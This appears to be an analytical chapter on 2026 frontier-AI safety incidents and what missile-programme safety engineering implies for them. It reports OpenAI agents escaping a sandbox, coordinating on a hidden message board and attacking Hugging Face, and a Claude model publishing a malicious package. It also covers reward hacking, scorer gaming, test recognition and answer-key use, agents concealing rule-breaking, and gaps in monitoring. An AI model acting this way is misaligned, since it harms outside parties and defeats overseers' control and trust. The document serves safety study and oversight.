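On the day OpenAI published its account of the long-running model, its security staff were discovering a much worse failure. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model that runs code and uses tools over many steps without waiting for a person.

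OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the test, ExploitGym, in which agents had to break into sample software and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was not supposed to have internet access. OpenAI had left out some of its usual safeguards in order to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI's technical report, also published on August 26, gives this sequence:

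| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-May | Agents in training start leaving one another notes in an internal service for installing software |
| Late May | Some agents reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices |
| June 27 | Responders trace a security alert to ExploitGym but advise that the run need not stop |
| July 4–6 | Agent activity crashes the service; OpenAI takes it offline and blocks the routes it has found |
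| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI investigates a separate alert and connects its agents to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part |

OpenAI also let in three outside investigators. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. The investigators had only six days on the premises. They relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts,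 and they describe these tools as often unreliable.

OpenAI says the attack was mainly an attempt to cheat by looking up solutions, while METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many had already worked out how to produce the flags. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version did not check this, so attacking another company did not improve the agents' scores.

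Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as the others (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). During training, OpenAI had also rewarded persistence, sometimes including attempts to get around a broken task, and the agents rarely gave up.

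### Why the first repair did not hold

OpenAI's early July repair failed about a day after the evaluations resumed. Its engineers had blocked the known routes out of the sandbox, which dealt with a weak service but didn't change the model's behavior. The model behind most of the attack had trained while agents could reach both a message board and the internet, and it soon found new ways to reach them.

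OpenAI also lacked a shared understanding of the problem. One team had seen the message board in May, and responders saw it again in June, but the leaders handling the July outage did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. The June 27 alert came two weeks before the break-in.

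After July 20 the company blocked ExploitGym and cut the research sandboxes off from outside networks. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the model responsible. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company also paused RL training for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold in late August.

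The repairs covered several parts of the loop:

- Engineers isolated the sandboxes more strictly and added independent network barriers, so that one flaw would not be enough to let an agent out.
- OpenAI extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning, known as the chain of thought, to all RL training and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools.
- If a severe alert goes out and responders can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
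- New training rewards agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and teaches them to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents.

The monitoring is expensive. OpenAI estimated in August that it adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the records of the July incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system sent an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but engineers already knew what had happened in July, so the replay can't show how well the system would detect an unfamiliar kind of failure.

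### What followed at OpenAI

In September, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The barrier had failed again, for a different reason than before. The monitoring system flagged the access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Detection was much faster than in July, when 11 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that exposed them.

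OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. It then had teams of agents try to break out of the restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One of those flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses, so the exercise helped people outside the company too.

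Outside reviewers still found weaknesses. METR and Redwood reported several on October 22 from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

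Testing before release also led OpenAI to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. The model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. It was less honest about its own actions and more willing to go beyond its task without permission. OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base.

### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic began searching its test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office. It found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The earliest was in April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months.

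An outside partner had built the evaluations involved. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 outside systems installed it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, describes the company's response. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its internal ones, and suspended higher-risk RL tasks for several weeks. It built a monitor that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs. Outside testers must now agree to check that a sandbox is sealed, confirm that each task has a solution, and state clearly which systems are off limits.

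Anthropic later corrected both its count and its diagnosis. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. In August, while gathering records for METR, staff found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. A wider scan of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since Claude appeared to believe that the internet it had reached was a simulation. Further experiments cast doubt on this. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record and added clearer signs that the systems were real, but it generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Sealing the sandbox would have prevented the incidents without correcting the model's willingness to cause harm in order to finish a task.

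Anthropic had been trying for months to remove one likely source of such behavior. In February it discarded three days of another model's training after seeing signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by fooling the scoring system. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks in use. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

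Anthropic also tested whether training on flawed tasks could produce dangerous behavior. It trained a model on 80 real flawed tasks that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, the model then attacked systems outside its sandbox and tampered with its own scoring. Before this training, the same model did not go nearly as far. The comparison is good evidence that cheating in training can contribute to such failures, although Anthropic used an unusually high concentration of flawed tasks and does not consider them the only cause.

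### Evidence that repairs can work

Anthropic's newer models behave better in a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, but they still fail often. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of trials, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result may not carry over to real systems.

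In a broader test in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*) had AI agents look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). All ten already had public benchmarks.

For each behavior, five agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. Another AI model first checked the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behavior of a stronger model.

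The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model's score rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the method has closed 75 percent of the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results. A method that closes 90, 90 and 10 percent of three gaps scores 43 percent, while an ordinary average would give 63. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

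The best methods reduced all ten behaviors, closing between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods developed against only one benchmark did not generalize.

On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced researchers averaged 20 percent. But Anthropic says the agents' best method was only 20 percent ahead of the best human proposal. Across the study, 28 researchers had up to eight hours each to develop an idea, but they could not improve it based on results. The agents could submit about 150 methods for each behavior.

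Picking the best of 150 results also overstates how good the chosen method is. If all the methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about 2 points (one standard deviation), the highest score would be about 5 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and their tests on unseen benchmarks and larger models help show that the gains were real.

The agents also sometimes cheated. Monitors found attempts in 39 of 1,601 agent records (2.4 percent), and the researchers excluded them. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark or hid that they had broken a rule. Monitoring depends partly on agents revealing such plans in their reasoning, and Anthropic warns that future models might not do so.

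In a separate trial, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Within 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. But the trial measured only the same ten behaviors, so it doesn't show that so little training would be enough for everything a released model has to do.

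The study starts after someone has noticed a failure and built tests for it, but rare or new failures may have no such tests. The researchers also did not check whether their repairs would survive extensive further RL training, which developers use to make models more capable.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a related worry about giving AI more of this work. Many important research tasks have no clear right answer, so an agent's output could look convincing but contain a serious error that neither people nor other agents notice. The developers would then be confident in an unsafe model. The benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' study reduce that danger, but only for the behavior they measure.

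### Analysis before exposure

Developers have also tried to decide in advance when a model needs stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first policy for doing this to 2023 and counts twelve in all. The policies generally use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises to take extra precautions. In May 2026 OpenAI described its policy, the Preparedness Framework, as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

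A threshold can lead a company to act before an accident. On August 7 OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, and it extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. But someone has to measure a model's ability to tell whether it has reached a threshold, and the agents attacked Hugging Face during such a measurement. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the attack, so precautions that began at release would not have applied to it.

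*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did, and Anthropic published sketches of possible AI safety cases in 2024. The sketches are for a hypothetical model so capable that its developers can't rule out that it could cheat on their tests or undermine their monitoring.

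A safety case applies only "in a given context", and one for offering a model to customers would rely on filters that were switched off in ExploitGym. A separate case for the evaluation would have had to claim that agents could not reach the internet and list everything that claim depended on, including the service for installing software. A reviewer could then have asked what would happen if that service had an unknown flaw. But OpenAI had already tested and approved the sandbox, so its staff might have written a persuasive case around the same mistaken assumption.

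AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI had set out how to make a safety case for training a new model and was trying to put it into practice in September 2026. He thought full implementation would be a great improvement, though perhaps not enough.

By November 18 OpenAI had adopted part of this approach. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass one safety review before moving from research to use by employees and another before release to customers. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models only if they have no live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to break out of the training environment. The company therefore still relies on finding failures by experiment, but it tries to cause them itself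 where they can do less harm.

OpenAI makes these judgments itself. An internal advisory group may review them, and a committee of the OpenAI foundation's board oversees the process. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint safety standards body by early 2027.

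## Whether the conditions of the missile programs hold for frontier AI

How much OpenAI and Anthropic can learn from running their models depends on how well they meet the six conditions for learning from failure. AI developers meet some of these conditions better than any missile program did, and others worse.

### Whether losses are affordable

Every missile test used up a missile, whereas a developer can run the same AI model millions of times, and a bad answer is usually no more expensive than a good one. By the 3/n rule, a million independent trials without a failure would put the failure rate below about 3 in a million, far lower than any missile program could show.

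But people also use models on a huge scale. If a service handled a billion requests a day, 3 failures in a million would mean 3,000 failures a day. Bloomfield and Rushby, who specialize in the safety of critical systems such as aircraft flight controls, warn in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that minor risks may become intolerable at such volumes.

Training is much more expensive than testing. In *Putting up Bumpers*, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman proposes repeatedly catching and correcting a model's faults. He concedes that each correction could mean discarding much of an expensive training run.

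A developer can often withdraw a model after release, but that doesn't undo what the model has already done. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it), other people can keep using their copies. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the loss of secret information as another irreversible harm. They want developers to ask how much damage a bad decision could do before anyone noticed it.

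Tests can also harm outsiders, as the attack on Hugging Face did. Most AI failures do far less damage than the loss of a missile, but they are a poor guide to how much damage the worst could do.

### Whether tests resemble use

A missile tested in Florida might behave differently in Wyoming, but it could not detect that it was being tested, as some AI models apparently can. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was answering questions from BrowseComp, a test of web research, and guessed from their oddly specific form that they came from a benchmark. It then identified the benchmark, found the answer key and used it.

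Models don't always mention such suspicions. Anthropic looked for signs of them in a model's internal activity and found them in about 26 percent of problems from a coding benchmark and 16 percent of cases in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1 percent of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behavior. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, tested whether it does by altering a model's reasoning. The model acted covertly more often when they suppressed reasoning about its situation, and less often when they introduced reasoning about being tested.

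Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behavior in test-like conditions minus its rate in ordinary use. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5 percent of tests and the differential is −20 percentage points. It would then scheme in 25 percent of cases in ordinary use, well above the 10 percent safety limit it appeared to meet in tests.

An average score can't distinguish a model that behaves well only on tasks that look like tests from one that behaves well half the time on all tasks. If half of a benchmark's tasks look like tests and half look like ordinary work, both models score 50 percent, however many tasks the developer adds in the same proportion. The developer can tell them apart only by comparing their scores on the two halves.

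Other evidence suggests that the effect may be small. *SayDo* (2026) reports tests in which models controlled robots. On hazardous tasks where their reasoning was visible, models appeared to suspect a test in 19 percent of single-response trials and 6 percent of trials in which they saw the results of their actions and continued. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the trials where it showed suspicion and 39 percent of the others.

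If suspicion caused that whole gap and arose in a fifth of trials, the measured rate would be 36 percent instead of 39. *SayDo* also reports that suspicion did not systematically influence outcomes. In one trial, a model reasoned that refusing might be the right response to a simulated test, decided that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured.

Developers can also make tests more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes using ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers made their forecasts without seeing the outcomes.

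Being able to rehearse with real conversations is a large advantage over missile engineers, who had no sample of real wars to use. But the conversations exclude business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A separate experiment simulates agents that rely heavily on tools, which the researchers call especially challenging. The serious incidents of 2026 involved such agents.

### Whether failures are visible

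An exploding Atlas missile was obvious, but some missile faults stayed hidden. AI developers have much better records than missile engineers did, since they can save every word and command a model produces. Someone still has to recognize the failure in those records. Anthropic had records of a January 2026 incident for about seven months before its staff noticed it.

Bowman argues that developers can detect dangerous misalignment. He writes that Anthropic has seen "essentially no naturally-occurring cases" that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This evidence is limited because developers can't count failures they haven't found, and because he wrote when Claude 3.7 was new, before the 2026 incidents. He also acknowledges that behavioral tests can't sharply distinguish a mistake from a deliberate pattern of bad behavior.

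Agents may also change what counts as normal. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) discusses a coding agent inside an AI company. The company adds the agent's code, tests and documentation to its codebase, which the agent reads before its next task. If the agent keeps making the same mistake, the mistake gradually enters the tests that should catch it. An engineer could then see the tests pass and have no reason to look further.

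### Whether causes can be found

Army engineers traced the breakup of a Jupiter missile to sloshing propellant and reproduced the problem on a railroad flatcar. AI researchers can reproduce failures even more closely by restarting a model from a point in its record and changing one detail, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5. They can also test versions saved at different stages of training to see when a behavior first appeared.

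Developers can't yet look inside a network and reliably trace the cause of a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby write that developers lack a detailed understanding of how learned models work, so they must test them from the outside, which gives "very low confidence".

Bowman aims only to find an approximate cause, good enough to fix the problem rather than hide its first symptoms. His example is Claude 3.7, which showed signs of reward hacking on coding tasks before training was complete. Anthropic changed the training, which reduced the problem, but in 2026 the company was still discarding days of training because of reward hacking.

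Some causes are outside the network and much easier to find. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) cites a healthcare model that used patients' past costs to estimate how sick they were. Less had been spent on Black patients than on others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Investigators could discover this, or an internet connection that someone forgot to close, without tracing the model's inner workings.

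### Whether fixes carry over

Some missile repairs carried over to later missiles, but the first three Atlas E missiles still failed. Some AI repairs also carry over. For example, Chen and colleagues' training methods carried over to larger models. A barrier outside the model can also protect against later models, unless they are better at finding ways through it.

Carlucci and colleagues describe how an upgrade can undo existing protection. If a company replaces its coding agent overnight and keeps the monitor's settings for the old model, the monitor will work as before but may miss what the new agent does. Ariane 5 had a similar problem with equipment that had worked safely on Ariane 4.

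Safeguards can also weaken gradually, even when nothing is upgraded. Staff grant exceptions to the rules, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and review more code with the same number of people. Each decision may be reasonable, but the same pressure to work faster can weaken every safeguard at once.

A repair that works in tests may also fail in use. When OpenAI and Apollo trained models not to scheme, covert behavior fell, but the models became more aware of their situation. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that some of the improvement may have come from the models recognizing that they were being tested.

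### Whether there is time to fix

In February 1958 the Air Force lost two Atlas missiles to the same short circuit, thirteen days apart. AI developers can respond faster, because they can block every copy of a model they control from using a dangerous tool. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 also show that a company can stop training while engineers work on a fix.

Agents act quickly, though, and Carlucci and colleagues question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough. If each agent took one action every ten seconds, 1,200 agents would take 216,000 actions in that time, so even a correct order to shut them down could come too late.

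New models also arrive quickly. Anthropic had published a system card (a document describing a model and its test results) for Opus 4.7 by May 2026, two months after its report on Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp. Developers might need more than two months to find out whether a repair prevents a rare failure. Bowman says his approach can succeed only if competition and regulation leave developers as much time as they need.

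### Applying system safety to AI

The conditions of the missile programs hold only partly for frontier AI, which suggests adding hazard analysis to testing, as those programs did. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that developers and researchers have so far applied system safety to frontier AI only to a limited extent, and that there is no stable scientific consensus on how to manage its risks.

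Much of the existing work uses Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method Leveson developed. It treats accidents as failures of control, where a controller can be a person, a team or a piece of software. Analysts work through four steps:

1. They list the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They map which controllers give commands to which parts of the system, and what information comes back.
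3. For each command, they ask whether it could be dangerous if nobody gave it, if someone gave it in the wrong situation, if it came at the wrong time, or if it lasted too long or not long enough.
4. They work out how each dangerous case could happen.

The third step would have shown that the silo elevator could crush a missile, because the command to raise the elevator was dangerous while the door was closed.

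Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tried the method on a hypothetical AI company. An agent of unknown trustworthiness runs experiments there with access to secret code. Another model monitors it, a person checks suspicious work, and a team can shut it down. Mylius concentrated on one hazard, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company, and followed four dangerous cases to possible causes:

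| What goes wrong | How it could happen |
|---|---|
| The team shuts the agent down too late | Managers want urgent research finished, and security staff lack the authority to insist |
| Resetting the agent's memory doesn't work | The reset function has a bug, and nothing checks that the memory is gone |
| The human auditor approves malicious work | The agent persuades the auditor that it is safe |
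| The agent remembers things it should have lost | It hides information in files it is allowed to change |

Only the memory reset involves a broken part.

The last case resembles what happened at OpenAI about a year later, when agents in training left one another notes in a service for installing software. The match isn't exact, because Mylius imagined one agent leaving information for itself. The relevant entry in a list of hazards is also easier to spot after an incident. Still, an analyst who asked where agents could store information might have checked that service.

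Mylius did not analyze a real company's system, estimate how likely any of these cases was, or compare the results with those of experts using another method, so the study can't show that STPA finds more hazards than a good workshop would. Mylius recommends that companies run a small trial and cites one at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of its services. They found defects, and fixing them early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

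Carlucci and colleagues combined STPA with two related methods and applied them to a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. They found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. For example, the documents named someone who could expand a model's deployment but nobody who could cut it back. A real company may have given someone that job without saying so publicly. The researchers did not rank the problems because they lacked data on severity and likelihood.

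Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) use the method in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* to find ways that people could lose control of a system containing AI. They say their framework does not address alignment. They leave open whether it could apply to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and there is no evidence either way.

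### The missing theory

Missile engineers could base their analysis on physics. The Fletcher Committee could estimate how long random signals would take to trigger Minuteman's decoder because its members knew how the decoder moved from one step to the next. Nobody can make a similar calculation of how often a new AI agent will attack another company. If analysis requires a theory of how the system works, AI developers may have to learn by experiment, as Leveson accepts that early aircraft builders did.

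Bloomfield and Rushby explain the difficulty by dividing the engineering of a critical system into eight steps. In the first five, engineers describe the system's surroundings and requirements, identify hazards, set safety requirements and check that these deal with the hazards. They then specify how the system will work, verify that it works that way, and present the overall case for its safety.

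Specifying and verifying a model's behavior is hard because the behavior is learned, and developers don't know in detail how the model works. The first five steps are also hard for general-purpose models, because developers don't know where customers will use them, whereas missile designers knew what a missile was for.

In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes, who studies AGI safety, draws a comparison from his earlier job as a physicist at a firm whose engineers built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe. The engineers knew exactly what each device had to do and in what conditions. They predicted its performance from its parts and compared the prediction with measurements from many tests. The sensor worked the first time it flew through the Sun's outer atmosphere.

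Byrnes then imagines an AGI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. Nobody could write a specification for its daily decisions, because its value would come from ideas nobody had thought of yet.

The contrast with missiles is real but easy to exaggerate. Missile engineers understood their relays well, but they did not know what a nearby nuclear explosion would do to Minuteman's buried cables. Even good theory doesn't remove the need for hazard analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft accident has come from software that failed to meet its specification. They attribute the accidents to inadequate requirements, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers did not properly handle the failure of a single sensor.

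### Bounding a hazard without predicting the model

Engineers can sometimes prevent a loss without knowing what a component will do. Bloomfield and Rushby describe setting limits within which a system is safe and adding a separate guard to enforce them. A reactor's protection system can work from a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity, without tracking everything inside the core. Design can protect even better by making a loss impossible, so that nobody has to estimate its probability. For example, a civil power reactor can't explode like a nuclear bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material.

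Minuteman's Launch Enable System used the same principle, because it could disconnect the igniter whatever the launch-order circuits did. Similarly, if the computers used to train an AI agent had no physical connection to the internet, the agent could not attack a website from them, whatever it tried. Hazard analysis would help developers decide where they need such barriers.

Kroll and colleagues also reject the idea that AI needs an entirely new kind of safety engineering. They say AI systems are "not so novel nor resistant to assessment" if analysts study both the model and the people, incentives and procedures around it. Their argument is strongest for systems already in use, because they set aside hypothetical future ones.

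A serious limit of guards is that someone has to define the danger in terms a guard can check. Blocking network traffic from a sealed computer is simple, but deciding whether an email is part of a fraud is much harder. Byrnes considers the suggestion that engineers need only specify what an AGI must not do, such as break the law, and answers that nobody knows how to do that reliably either.

The other limit is that an agent can search for a way past a barrier, which a faulty relay can't do. OpenAI's agents found several ways out of their sandbox in 2026. An agent might also persuade the person in charge of the barrier to let it through. A model in a sealed laboratory is therefore much easier to contain than one that customers expect to send email, spend money and write software.

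### Bumpers and first attempts

Bowman accepts that developers won't have a good theory of alignment in time and proposes doing without one. He compares his plan to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. Developers would train a model, run many kinds of checks on it, and look for the cause of any warning sign. They would go back to an earlier stage of training, change the training method and try again, until the warnings stopped. They would keep monitoring the model after release. He hopes that about half a dozen largely independent checks would catch any dangerous model of roughly human ability.

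If six methods each miss 30 percent of dangerous models and their misses are independent, all six miss only about 0.07 percent of those models (0.3^6). But if 1 dangerous model in 20 can recognize every kind of test, about 5 percent get through. A shared cause could likewise defeat Minuteman's safeguards together.

Repeating the process until a model passes also carries a risk. Let a be the chance that a training attempt produces a well-aligned model, and m the chance that a badly aligned one passes every test. If well-aligned models always pass, the chance that the first model to pass is badly aligned is:

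(1 − a) × m / (a + (1 − a) × m)

With tests that catch 99 percent of badly aligned models, m is 0.01:

| Chance that an attempt is well aligned | Average attempts until one passes | Chance that the passing model is badly aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2 | 1% |
| 10% | 9 | 8% |
| 1% | 50 | 50% |

The same tests can therefore give good protection or almost none, depending on how often training goes wrong. The calculation leaves out what developers learn from each attempt, which should improve the next one. It also assumes that the tests keep working, but Bowman warns that repeated attempts can select for models that evade them. He thinks excellent tests might keep working for thousands of rounds, while two or three weak ones could fail after a few.

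Byrnes also starts from the lack of a theory but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He says that safe tests are possible, but that AGIs have to behave well the first time they can spread around the world and take power irreversibly. He compares gradual development to setting off a bomb at one-tenth of its full power, then two-tenths, to find out whether the full explosion would ignite the atmosphere. He considers high-reliability engineering the bare minimum for such a system but says he doesn't know how to apply it.

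Bowman and Byrnes disagree mainly about how different the dangerous systems will be from the ones developers can test. Bowman expects early human-level systems to differ from today's mostly in degree, so similar methods could keep working. He agrees that his assumptions would probably fail for systems that reason much better than people, but he hopes that trustworthy early systems will be doing much of the safety research by then. Byrnes expects AGI to be a different type of AI, working in a world unlike any test environment. If he is right, a long record of successful repairs to current models would be poor evidence that the next kind is safe.

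The evidence on the six conditions compares as follows:

| Condition | Missile programs | Frontier AI: in favor | Frontier AI: against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses are affordable | Yes for test missiles, no for an accidental launch | Test runs are cheap, and developers can often withdraw a release | Training is costly; published weights and some harms are permanent |
| Tests resemble use | Partly, but nobody could test a nuclear war | Real conversations can make tests more realistic | Models may recognize tests, and agents meet new situations |
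| Failures are visible | Explosions were, dormant faults often weren't | Developers can record everything a model writes or does | Staff overlooked serious incidents for months |
| Causes can be found | Often, with good flight data | Researchers can replay failures and change one detail | They can't reliably trace causes inside a network |
| Fixes carry over | Some did, but new versions brought new faults | Some training methods work on larger models | An upgrade can outgrow its monitor |
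| There is time to fix | Often too little under concurrency | Developers can restrict every copy they control and pause training | Agents act within seconds, and new models arrive within months |
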